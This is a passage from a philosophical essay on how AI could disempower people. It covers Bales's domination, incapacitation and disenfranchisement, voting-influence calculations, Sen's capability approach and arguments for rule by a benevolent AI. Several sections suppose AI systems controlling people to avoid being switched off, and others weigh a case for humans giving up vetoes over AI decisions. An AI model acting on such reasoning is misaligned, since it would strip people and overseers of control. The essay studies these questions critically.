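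The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe looks more like Hayward's cities than like a landlord turning people away. Firms and governments adopt AI one at a time, for ordinary reasons, and the combined effect is something few of them wanted. Hayward's view is more useful for judging what people have lost, and Lukes's for deciding who should be held responsible for the loss, since the family is just as far from the grandmother whether or not anyone is to blame. Both agree that people can share political responsibility for changing an outcome even when it is nobody's fault.

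### From AI gaining power to people losing it

Bales uses the difference between power-over and power-to to challenge a tempting argument. According to this argument, AI systems will gain power, and whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so other parties, very likely including people, will lose power.

The opening premise is true of domination, one kind of power-over, because nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, and those are forms of power-to. Power-to can grow without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and patients can then do more as well. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the meaning of "power" changes partway through the argument.

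The argument needs further premises to work, and which ones it needs depends on which of Bales's three forms of disempowerment is meant. These are *domination* (illegitimate power over people), *incapacitation* (the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life) and *disenfranchisement* (humanity's loss of influence over civilisation). Power over people can also be legitimate, as in Allen's example of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good.

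One party can dominate another without ever interfering, a point Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Bales thinks very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would probably dominate people in this sense, so he focuses on whether they would use their power.

AI systems might control people to make them work for the systems, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. Both motives apply only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. A weak system can't overpower people, whereas an extremely strong one may not need their labour or have reason to fear their anger. If capabilities rise fairly smoothly, AI may pass through the zone, and people may even get their freedom back afterwards. There may also be no such zone, because any system strong enough to control people would already be too strong to need to.

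Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by trading than by using force. Force invites retaliation, and people could use other AI systems against the attacker or ally with its rivals. Countries often buy from one another what they might have tried to seize, partly because war harms even the winner. Trade can also be used to control people, and Bales mentions critics who say this of the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative. But anyone who relies on this possibility has to explain how trade with AI would disempower people.

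The other repair, which doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone, is that AI systems could harm people simply by acquiring and using power-to, for example by taking land and energy that people need, without giving anyone an order. Much depends on how far the systems' goals extend. A system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could always use more. If some systems have goals of the second kind and can take nearly everything, people could lose even what they need to live decently.

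In 2024, Bales thought the case for such premises was speculative and the likelihood of radical disempowerment unsettled. He mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment would be bad. He also assumes that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing, so his argument doesn't cover the stewardship case, although his categories can still be applied to it. In that case, people are not incapacitated. In version two, they are disenfranchised if the systems follow their own judgement. Whether they are dominated depends on what makes power legitimate, which Bales largely leaves open. If ruling for people's benefit is enough to make power legitimate, they are not dominated. Bales does say that a power-holder who benefits people without acting for their sake still dominates them, and that one must weigh this harm against the benefits.

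### Power that nobody gains

People can also lose power without anyone else gaining it. Suppose the city replaces its housing system with a lottery. While the lottery runs, officials can no longer decide who lives where, nor can applicants or anyone else. The same could happen by accident if many landlords used competing AI systems to set rents, and rents moved in ways that no landlord or system had chosen. Bales mentions a society-wide version, in which AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand it well enough to shape it.

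One party can lose power without another gaining it if power is not a thing that passes between them. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that power is a relation rather than a thing people possess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2020) says that a party's power comes from its capacities together with what its surroundings allow, so a change in the surroundings can be enough to remove it.

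There is probably no total amount of power to conserve. Dahl remarked that he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power without treating the two cases as comparable. Anyone who says that AI will gain exactly the power that people lose needs a common scale for cases far more varied than these.

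Shares of influence are different, because they must add up to one. In another of Bales's scenarios, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People's share of influence becomes tiny, though they can still do everything on Earth that they could do before. Bales calls this disenfranchisement but is unsure whether it is disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on whether it is undesirable. Those who think people have lost something here can't point to anything people used to control, so they have to argue that how people's influence compares with AI's matters in itself, or that people had a claim to shape a future they had not yet reached.

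## Disempowerment of a person, a group and the species

Humanity can keep all of its influence while almost every human being loses theirs. Suppose a dictator acquires AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police, tax collectors and censors. Dictators have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and regimes have fallen when those people refused, but this dictator doesn't need them. Events would still go differently if the dictator wanted something else, so a measure of humanity's influence as a whole would show no loss, even though nobody else's wishes make any difference.

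Individuals can also gain control over their own lives while people collectively lose control over their society. A woman might have an AI assistant that is entirely loyal to her. It finds her a better job, gets her insurer to pay her claim, and reminds her of her plans when she is about to drop them, so she has more control over her life than her parents had over theirs. Everyone else has an assistant too, and the assistants bargain so fast, and about so much, that their bargaining determines prices, working hours and eventually laws, without any person or parliament choosing them. People still have some influence, since the bargains would come out differently if people wanted different things. But they have no control over their society, because they can't set a goal for it and reliably achieve it.

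A class or a country can also lose out while humanity as a whole does not. If AI takes over clerical work, a country that lives by selling such work abroad loses its income and probably much of its influence in trade talks, while the countries that own the AI may gain both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI specialists, quotes one who considers poorer countries very vulnerable because the countries with the most AI would be able to decide and react much faster than the rest.

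### Whether most people have any influence to lose

Some writers on AI argue that replacing human rulers with AI would change little for most people, who already have almost no influence. The median person does a job that somebody else would do about as well, and buys things in markets too large for one customer to affect. They have no control over booms and slumps, and they had no say in the introduction of smartphones. Recommendation systems choose much of what they watch. Powerful people don't have much more influence outside their own field, since a finance minister can't stop a fashion and a technology billionaire can't end a recession.

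Yet most people are reasonably happy, because they care far more about their families, friends and hobbies than about the course of history. On this view, they have little reason to mind if AI systems one day replace the bureaucrats, bankers and engineers whose decisions affect them. They might even gain if AI governed with more regard for them than governments show now. The argument assumes that people keep some income from property or redistribution, without which they could end up in absolute disempowerment.

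This is mostly right as a description of one person acting alone, but it covers very little of what people can do together. Voting shows how large the difference between the two can be.

Suppose a million people vote on a yes-or-no question, each as likely to vote yes as no, and one more person then votes. Her vote changes the result only if the others tie. With N other voters, where N is even, the chance of a tie is the number of ways in which exactly half of them could vote yes, divided by the number of ways in which they could all vote:

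C(N, N/2) / 2ᴺ ≈ √(2/(πN))

With a million voters, her chance of deciding the referendum is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. This is also her influence as calculated by the earlier subtraction, because yes is 0.0008 more likely to win if she votes yes than if she votes no. If she voted in fifteen such referendums, she would have about a 1.2% chance of deciding at least one. The voters together nevertheless have an influence of 1, because yes is certain to win if they all want it and certain to lose if none of them do.

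A single voter is most likely to be decisive when each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each of the others had exactly a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie would fall to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. That figure is unrealistically small because it assumes we know the electorate's leanings precisely, which nobody does. If the true percentage could equally well be anything from 45 to 55, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000. The voters' joint influence is 1 in all these cases.

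The table compares the evenly split electorate with two other ways of deciding the same question.

| Who decides | Influence of one ordinary person | Influence of all ordinary people together | Influence of all people, including any dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voters | 0.0008 | 1 | 1 |
| A dictator armed with AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An AI that uses its own judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of figures hardly changes, so the argument about the median person is right that an individual loses hardly anything. But it doesn't follow that people together do too. Individual influences don't add up to the collective figure (a million times 0.0008 is about 800), because when a referendum is won by one vote, every vote on the winning side is decisive.

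Real electorates have much less influence than this one, since politicians break promises and listen to donors, so the collective loss is smaller. In the earlier research-budget example, the public's influence was 0.5 rather than 1, but losing 0.5 is still far more than losing 0.0008.

Even a 0.0008 chance of deciding the result may be worth having for a voter who cares about other people. If the better result is worth £1,000 to each of the million people, and she can tell which result is better, her vote is worth about 80 pence to her but about £800,000 to everyone together.

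A collective loss of this kind would be easy to miss. In a canvass of experts by Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie, reported by Columbia Gorge News, the main worry was a "cumulative reallocation of human agency" that people find hard to contest or even notice. The canvass was unscientific and drew 251 written answers from more than 4,000 invitations, so it shows only that some experts have this fear.

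### Losing a share in a decision

A voter benefits from the electorate's power even though she has little of her own, because politicians who can lose office have a reason to keep her hospital open. In the stewardship case, the hospital stays open anyway. It is less obvious whether losing her share in the decision is itself a loss to her.

Suppose an official removes one woman from the electoral register. Her influence falls only from 0.0008 to 0, but most people would say she has lost something serious, so a vote seems to be worth more than the influence it brings. However, much of the wrong is that everyone else keeps their vote, which marks her as inferior to them. An AI that took away everyone's vote at once would not rank any person below another, though it might rank them all below itself. The example therefore doesn't show that having a share in the decision matters apart from the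 influence it brings.

A better test is a case where everybody loses their share of control at the same time. Suppose the 300 adults of a village have always managed its forest by voting at a monthly meeting. Then a regional agency takes over, and the forest does better. Some villagers are glad to have the evening free. Others say that it used to be their forest, and they have a point even if no single vote ever decided the outcome. A motion that passed by 200 votes to 100 would still have passed if any one supporter had stayed home, but it passed because of their combined votes. Each supporter was therefore part of the cause, and the villagers lost that role when the agency took over.

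Whether this makes a villager's life go worse depends on whether welfare is more than pleasant experience. If taking part in shared projects is good for people, those who went to the meetings have lost something, and those who never went have lost less, perhaps only the chance to go. So the argument about the median person is still partly convincing, because many people make very little use of the share they have, and it is hard to believe that losing it would be a disaster for each of them.

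### Whether humanity itself can be harmed

If the losses to individuals are small and uneven, one might say that the real victim is humanity. This makes sense only if humanity itself can be harmed.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. A group is an agent if it has its own beliefs and goals and acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals, with reasonable consistency. Companies, courts and states can all meet this standard.

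Part of their case is that a group's views can't always be the majority views of its members. Suppose a committee of three councillors agrees to close a swimming pool if, and only if, the roof is unsafe and the repair is unaffordable. Ann believes both. Bob believes the roof is unsafe but the repair is affordable. Cath believes the repair is unaffordable but the roof is safe. A majority thinks the roof is unsafe, and a majority thinks the repair is unaffordable, yet a majority wants to keep the pool open. Together, these views contradict the agreed rule, so to be consistent the committee has to overrule a majority on something. It might, for instance, vote only on the roof and the cost, and then close the pool although two of its three members would keep it open. A committee that follows a procedure like this has a view of its own.

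Humanity has no such procedure, and nothing obliges its members to resolve their contradictions. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is better described as many states acting together than as one agent acting. So by List and Pettit's standard, humanity is at most a very weak agent. A dictator who ruled the whole planet could give humanity more unity of purpose than it has ever had, which suggests that people who worry about disempowerment are not trying to protect humanity's status as an agent.

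Even if a group is an agent, its disempowerment is not necessarily a harm in itself. If a company closes and everyone connected with it finds something better, few people would grieve for the company. List and Pettit, who argue that groups can be agents, think a group agent's rights should depend on the interests of individual people.

That leaves two ways to understand a loss to the species. The world may contain less of value although nobody is worse off, or individuals may lose something they could only have had together. When a couple divorce, for example, they both lose a marriage that neither could have had alone, but the marriage isn't a third victim. Self-government may be similar. This second reading seems more natural, because it explains why people mind the loss without adding a victim beyond the individuals themselves. But it also means that anyone who calls the loss enormous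 has to explain what individuals lose. If each of eight billion people loses only a tiny amount, the loss is enormous only if tiny losses add up in that way, which some philosophers deny.

### Rule by a few humans

Critics of the gradual scenario think AI is more likely to leave a few humans in charge than none. Suppose each AI system does what its owner wants. A company run by AI then still belongs to its shareholders, who can collect the profits without understanding the business, as many already do. If AI systems began to spend the world's wealth on things no human wanted, the owners would have strong reasons to stop them, and a politician could win an election by promising to. For all humans to lose power, shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt officials would all have to lose out at the same time. The critics say they have yet to see a concrete and plausible account of how that would happen.

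One reply is that people can get what they ask for and still be worse off. Someone who prefers not to hear bad news may get an assistant that withholds it, and only later regret this. Owners who depend on AI for every report and decision could also end up like the pampered monarch, whose state runs without him. The same could happen to the dictator, in which case rule by a few people would lead to rule by no one.

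The critics have the stronger case as long as AI systems obey their owners, because somebody is then still in control. But everyone else can still lose their influence. In the table, ordinary people's joint influence falls from 1 to 0 when the dictator takes over, so they have none left to lose if an AI then displaces the dictator. Anyone who thinks this second change is also bad for them has to explain why it matters to people without influence that their ruler is human.

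### How experts defined and rated the loss of agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues offer some evidence of which danger specialists take more seriously. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can change their answers in later rounds. From a list of 24 risks, the 272 experts rated the severity of the ones they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

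The definition of this risk covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It lists possible results for individuals, who may feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life, or grow mentally feeble. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the study in slightly different words, saying people may be "left disempowered" rather than feel so, but it too is mainly about individual lives. A separate risk, power centralization, covers losses to groups when power and resources collect among those who own or have access to powerful AI. No category specifically covers humanity as a whole losing its influence.

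The experts' comments suggest that they read the definition differently. One was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Another feared that millions of AI agents would produce patterns nobody intended, in a system that people depended on too much to switch off. A third put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with practical precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Readers can't tell from an average of such answers how worried the experts were about the disempowerment of a person, a group or the species in particular.

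Power centralization ranked fourth for severity, at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and 11% even with practical precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, which put it second. Loss of agency was not in the top five in either ranking.

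This supports the critics to some extent, at least for the near future, but a five-year horizon understates any loss that takes decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also find it harder to picture severe harm from gradual social change than from, say, a cyberattack. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial losses to violations of rights and democratic norms, but had no separate category for a loss of agency that did no other damage. An expert who thought such a loss bad in itself would have had to count it under rights or democracy, or leave it out.

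## Freedom to pursue one's goals and freedom to live well

Most measures of welfare, like the experts' severity scale, don't record a loss of agency that does no other damage. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a way of describing people's lives that includes such a loss. In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), the published version of his Dewey Lectures, he considers a person both as someone whose life can go well or badly and as someone who pursues goals. He thinks neither view can be reduced to the other.

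### Well-being and agency, achieved and possible

Sen starts from *functionings*, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed, reading or seeing friends. A person's *capability* is the range of combinations of functionings she could achieve. Counting her possessions isn't enough to measure it, because two people with identical bicycles can't get around equally well if one is disabled. Heitzig and Potham built their measure of human power on the idea of capability.

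Economists usually value a set of options only as much as the best option in it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that on this view a consumer who lost every option except the one she was going to pick would be as well off as before. He disagrees, using fasting as an example. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If the food disappears, he can no longer fast, although he eats no less than before. Sen therefore treats choosing x from a set of options S, written x/S, as a different outcome from choosing x from a smaller set T, written x/T. He might read *The Times* when he could read any paper, but refuse to read it if the government allowed nothing else. Similarly, someone could support AI government while there were alternatives, and object only once there were none.

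People can also have goals that don't concern their own lives. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, mentions someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter and ends up tired and anxious. If the shelter opened near her home, its opening made her freer to do what she cares about but lowered her well-being. In an example of Sen's that Pettit (2001) discusses in *Capability and Freedom*, an unconscious patient had earlier wanted to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors respect that wish and withhold the treatment, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. Sen thinks this serves the patient's liberty.

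Well-being and agency can each be assessed in terms of achievement or freedom. *Well-being achievement* is how well a person's life actually goes, and *well-being freedom* is the range of good lives open to her. *Agency achievement* is how far her goals are realised, including goals that don't benefit her, and *agency freedom* is her ability to pursue them. Sen counts only goals that a person has reason to value, which excludes a wish to bully the neighbours.

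### The four cells in the stewardship case

Suppose Ruth, a citizen in the stewardship case, wants to stay healthy and see a lot of her grandchildren. She also wants her country to close a fishery so that the penguins on a remote island can recover, although fish would cost more and she will never see the penguins. Most voters agree with her about the fishery.

Ruth is healthier, richer and safer than she would have been under human rule, so her well-being achievement is higher, and it is equally high in both versions. Sen thinks choosing may itself be a valuable functioning. If so, she may have lost a little well-being achievement too, but the case doesn't settle that.

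Her well-being freedom has mostly grown. She has the money and the years to learn the cello or move nearer to her grandchildren. But she cannot choose the life of a judge or minister whose decisions count.

Agency achievement is mixed. Ruth wants an end to childhood cancer, and the systems are bringing it about. But closing the fishery would make people slightly worse off, so systems that govern purely for people's welfare would keep it open even if voters wanted it closed.

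Her agency freedom has grown in private life, because she has more time and money for penguin charities, but it has shrunk over public decisions. In version one, the voters can still close the fishery, but they may have to take back control from systems that do everything else well. In version two, they can't close it unless the systems act on their wishes.

| Compared with human rule | Version one | Version two |
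|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | higher | higher by the same amount |
| Well-being freedom | higher in private life; no public office, though voters could restore it | higher in private life; no public office |
| Agency achievement | higher for goals the systems serve, lower for some others | much the same, except for people who want humans to keep the last word |
| Agency freedom | higher in private life; in public affairs, mainly the power to take back control | higher in private life; none in public affairs unless the systems act on people's wishes |

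A total of everyone's welfare covers only the top row, which is also the only row without a loss in it.

### Getting the result and working the levers

Suppose the systems do act on people's wishes, and close the fishery because most people want it closed. People then have what Sen calls *effective power*, because the result is what they would have chosen and comes about for that reason, no matter who carries it out. They lack procedural control, which means making the choices and running the procedures themselves. Sen calls this "control", but it differs from the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, because people can have it and fail every time. For example, citizens who run a fair referendum that officials then ignore have procedural control but no effective power.

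Sen thinks effective power is often enough for freedom. Police who prevent street crime serve his liberty because he doesn't want to be mugged, even though the police control whether it is prevented. By this standard, an AI that reliably followed people's wishes would make them freer than they are now. In the research-budget example, such an AI raised the public's influence from 0.5 to 0.9. But it would also take away their procedural control. So two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the AI empowers the public, because one is thinking of the results and the other of who produces them.

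People who leave decisions to others can still have power. *New working paper when is there power in not deciding* (2025), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, summarises a World Bank study of more than 1,800 adults in rural Kenya. Some people opted out of a decision because they trusted others to respect their preferences, which left them time for other things. The researchers call this effective power by proxy. They also count people who shape outcomes indirectly as having power, but these people often do so because of social norms or fear of a backlash, so this looks much less like freedom.

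Alkire describes a survey question that helps to tell such cases apart. People who leave a decision to someone else say whether they could make it themselves if they wished. The public could answer yes in version one but would have to answer no in version two.

Pettit calls what people have in version one *virtual control*. They let an arrangement run while it gives them what they want, and would change it if it stopped doing so. They may hardly ever need to act. Pettit is defending Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life in which people fare well only through constant choice and effort. If Pettit is right, people can prefer version one without wanting to spend more time at meetings.

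Procedure may still matter apart from results. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2020) gives the example of someone sentenced without a proper trial, and treats this as a possible violation of human rights whatever verdict a fair trial would have reached. But a defendant's right to a hearing does not include a right to run the court. So while the example supports caring about how a government reaches its decisions, it gives much less support to the idea that citizens have to make those decisions themselves.

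### Options that depend on someone's favour

In version two, people have effective power only as long as the systems keep respecting their wishes. Pettit argues that this isn't freedom, and that Sen's own reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

Pettit begins with a claim Sen accepts. If a man gets A when he prefers A, but would also get A if he preferred B, he isn't free in that choice. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit then argues that a man also isn't free if he gets whichever of A and B he prefers only while a powerful person feels kindly towards him. If he were, someone whose master kept interfering with him could become free by learning to flatter the master. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's case, and concludes that a free person's preferences must decide what he gets, regardless of anyone's favour.

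Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, gives his poor subjects food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals. The subjects flourish, they can refuse his gifts, and he will probably remain generous. Pettit says they have good prospects but lack capabilities, because nothing binds the ruler to continue. Pettit then imagines that they could do even better by fawning on the ruler and his favourites, and he expects most people to find this repellent.

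The ruler resembles the systems in version two, but the stewardship case lacks much of what makes the example persuasive. Pettit complains that good fortune of this kind is fragile, but the systems will go on governing well, and nobody has to flatter them. The only objection left is that people's options depend on a will other than their own. Pettit elsewhere calls this domination and thinks it is enough to make people unfree. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* illustrates the view with a wife who can make her own choices only because her husband allows it.

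Sen has objected that Pettit's view leaves out too much of what freedom involves, and the oil ruler's subjects illustrate the objection. If options that depend on the ruler's favour counted for nothing, they would be no freer now than when they were hungry and couldn't read. More plausibly, such options count for something, but less than options nobody can take away.

### When help from an AI benefits a person

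London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use capabilities to define when an AI system benefits someone. In slightly simplified notation, everything a person could achieve is the set

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c)}

Here x stands for the resources she can get, s for the conditions of her society, c for her own characteristics, f for a way of using what she has, and b for the functionings that result. She can choose x and f, but has to take s and c as they are.

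London and Heidari call an addition to Q a weak benefit, because almost any new gadget adds something to it. A voice-controlled speaker, for example, may only save someone from picking up her phone. They call a benefit meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or helps her live by her own considered idea of a good life. An AI that plans affordable meals for a person in early cognitive decline could do both.

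They also set two conditions for any interaction to be morally permissible. It must leave the person at least one way of living that is above a minimum level in every basic capability. And for each of the best lives she could have led by her own values, it must leave her an option at least as good in every respect she cares about.

The last condition is very demanding. Suppose a man cares about his health and about taking part in public decisions. Under human rule he can score 5 on health and 4 on participation, or 6 and 1. Under AI rule he can score only 9 and 1. His best total rises from 9 to 10, but no option now matches the 4 for participation, so the change is impermissible. It is probably impermissible even in version one, since he can't bring back public life on his own. The change may also fail the condition about minimum levels. London and Heidari take their basic capabilities from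 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Her list includes control over one's environment, which she understands to cover political participation.

But the same condition would rule out a cheaper way of making shoes if it ended the trade that a village cobbler loved. London and Heidari designed their model for systems that deal with individuals, and they do not settle how to rank the claims of different people. Using the model to test whole forms of government would be a mistake.

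Their account of paternalism applies better here. A friend may pull someone off the wrong train because he knows where she wants to go, she hasn't noticed the mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a minor imposition. An AI government that kept Ruth's fishery open for the voters' own good would not meet these conditions. The voters know how the decision would affect the price of fish, and the AI systems have plenty of time to argue with them.

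London and Heidari think help can go wrong in five ways. Suppose a daughter installs a monitoring system in her elderly mother's home. This is unjustified paternalism if the mother values her privacy above her safety. It is coercion if the daughter threatens to stop helping unless the system stays, and deception if she hides how much it records. It is exploitation if a company designed the system to steer the mother into purchases that profit only the company. Domination, the broadest of the five, is having enough power over someone's information or circumstances to get her to do what one wants, whatever she values.

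### Whether the lost freedom counts, and for how much

A critic can accept all four categories but hold that only well-being achievement ultimately matters. On this view, freedom is worth having because people mostly choose what is good for them. Pettit expects critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson to call the freedom to live badly a luxury if it makes people's lives worse overall.

The fasting example only partly answers the critic. A man who is fasting does lose something when the food disappears, but the critic can reply that fasting was part of what made his life go well, so the loss already counts as lower well-being. Sen allows for this, because his description of the achievement as x/S (x chosen from the set of options S) already includes the freedom to choose.

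Ruth's penguins are a harder case for the critic, because people want the fishery closed even though closing it would lower their welfare. The critic might reply that the penguins are what matter here, and that nothing would be missing if the systems protected them without being asked. That seems right for any single goal, but people's goals change, and agency freedom also covers the goals they will have later. The stewardship case guarantees only that the systems will keep serving people's welfare, which doesn't help voters who come to care about something else. So the critic may be right that agency freedom is a means, but it is a means to whatever people value, including things other than their own welfare.

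Sen also appeals to evidence about what people want. Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in India during the Emergency of the 1970s and lost the election that followed. He thinks this defeat showed that even the poorest people care about political freedom. They may well care about it, but the Emergency also brought a campaign of forced sterilisation, which gave voters another reason to be angry.

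Even if all four cells matter, Sen gives no formula for weighing them against each other. If AI rule gave Ruth's country ten more years of life expectancy but took away its agency freedom in public affairs, his framework wouldn't settle whether the country was better off overall. He accepts that weighting different capabilities is "inescapably evaluational". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes the approach as deliberately under-theorised, a feature that has drawn criticism and led Nussbaum to develop her own version.

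Sen's comparison of China and India shows how much can depend on the weights. China's famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, while India, where newspapers and opposition parties could shame the government into acting, avoided famines of that kind after independence. But China distributed food and health care more widely in normal times. India's higher ordinary death rate meant about 3.3 million extra deaths in 1981, and at that rate the extra deaths would exceed the famine's toll every nine years. Someone who values political liberty for its own sake still has to decide how many of those deaths it would outweigh.

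Pettit suggests that in normal circumstances people should perhaps never give up capabilities for better prospects, though he allows an exception for those who would otherwise starve. Taken literally, the suggestion would mean that people should refuse any improvement in health that reduced their secure freedom even slightly, which is hard to believe.

Comparing version one with version two doesn't require deciding how much welfare agency freedom is worth. Version one is at least as good in nearly every respect, so anyone who gives agency freedom any weight should prefer it, unless they expect people to take back control and then govern badly. Choosing between version two and human rule does require that decision, because people have more welfare under version two but more agency freedom in public affairs under human rule.

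## The case for accepting rule by a benevolent AI

Someone who would choose version two over human rule could argue as follows:

1. Human rule has a long record of war, poverty and neglect.
2. What matters most about a government is how well people's lives go under it.
3. A sufficiently able and well-meaning AI would make people's lives go much better than human rulers do.
4. No arrangement that kept people in charge, such as a human government with AI advisers, would do nearly as well.
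5. So people should accept rule by such an AI.

Premise 2 uses "most" rather than "only", so the argument still holds if agency freedom has some value, as long as the gain in welfare is worth more.

The record in premise 1 is mixed. Nearly five million children under five still die each year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat, but the number has fallen by more than half since 1990. The remaining deaths are due more to neglect than to ignorance, so a better ruler would need good will at least as much as intelligence.

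### From Plato's guardians to AI stewards

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. They call the one man who has studied it a useless stargazer. Plato concludes that people with decades of training in philosophy should rule. Dahl calls this idea guardianship, meaning rule by an elite who know what the public good requires and have the will to pursue it. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) also finds it in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. He opposes guardianship but doesn't think its abuse by brutal regimes refutes it, since abuse would then refute democratic ideas too.

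The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder version called epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, contrasts two of Brennan's positions. In a book, Brennan argued that uninformed and irrational voters should choose not to vote, and in an article he argued that they should not be allowed to. He holds that citizens can object to an electorate that ignored the evidence, just as a defendant can object to a jury that did so.

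Brennan's argument requires rulers to be competent, but not to be the best available. If some people are competent enough to govern, the argument gives them no reason to make way for an AI that knows more than they do.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), the fullest recent defence of AI stewardship, argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in their place. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, says that if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough to be president, he "would generally prefer the decisions of Claude to most presidents". He compares the change to electing representatives, which also hands decisions to someone else.

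He defends premise 4 with an example from chess. Giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would make Carlsen play worse. Suppose, similarly, that an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a human overseer is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 of every 100 questions, and the AI will be right on 28.5 of those. If the overseer always prevailed, they would therefore correct 3.5 mistakes and introduce 28.5. However, an overseer who stepped in only when almost certain could do more good than harm, so the example is a stronger argument against frequent vetoes than against having a veto at all.

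Bentham's Bulldog defends a future that also differs from the stewardship case. In it, AI systems would pursue whatever is morally best for all beings that can feel, including wild animals and conscious digital minds, which he expects to outnumber people enormously. He expects people to oppose many of the most important decisions, so he suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and the AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. He mainly argues that the gains to other beings would outweigh people's losses, which doesn't establish that people themselves would live better.

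### Authority as a service

Someone could agree that an AI makes the best policies and still ask why anyone has a duty to obey it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, answers with the *service conception*, on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions, which can be applied to an AI that tells farmers when they may pump water from a shared aquifer:

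- **Normal justification.** The farmers already have reason not to drain the aquifer, and they do better by that reason if they follow the schedule than if they each decide for themselves.
- **Independence.** Getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. This is plausible for pumping water but not for choosing whom to marry.
- **Dependence.** The AI bases the schedule on reasons that already apply to the farmers, such as needing water next year.

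If all three hold, the schedule replaces the farmers' own reasons about when to pump rather than adding to them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board is supposed to have weighed the members' reasons already, so members needn't weigh them again. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a similar argument about belief, that an AI's better track record is a reason to let its answer replace one's own.

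Under Raz's conditions, an AI has authority over some matters and not others. If Ruth and her fellow voters have good reason to protect the penguins, an AI that considers only human welfare ignores that reason and fails the dependence condition when it keeps the fishery open. The independence condition could exclude many more matters if people should govern themselves even when they do it worse than an AI would. But the autonomy Raz wants to protect, as Kirby describes it, consists mainly in shaping one's own life through projects and relationships. Setting a national health budget has little to do with that, which helps the case for AI rule.

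Another difficulty is whether people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but Kirby finds other passages that imply the opposite and thinks Raz has to choose between the two views. If people must be able to know, a benevolent AI has no authority over them until they can tell that it is benevolent. Otherwise, it can have authority even over people who have excellent grounds for distrusting it. Placani doubts that people can know whether the conditions are met, partly because they may have no way to compare the value of better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves.

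The service conception may also be wrong. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that it can't convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions. Anyone who is sure that democratic decisions have authority can take this as a reason to doubt Raz's theory.

### Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

In his lecture, Dahl questions whether guardians would know best. He asks whether the United States should fire its missiles at the Soviet Union if Soviet missiles were already on their way. Expertise in weapons isn't enough to answer this, because the question is partly moral, and Dahl sees no reason to think that the few people who make nuclear policy are especially good at moral questions. He suspects that their specialised work may even dull their moral sense.

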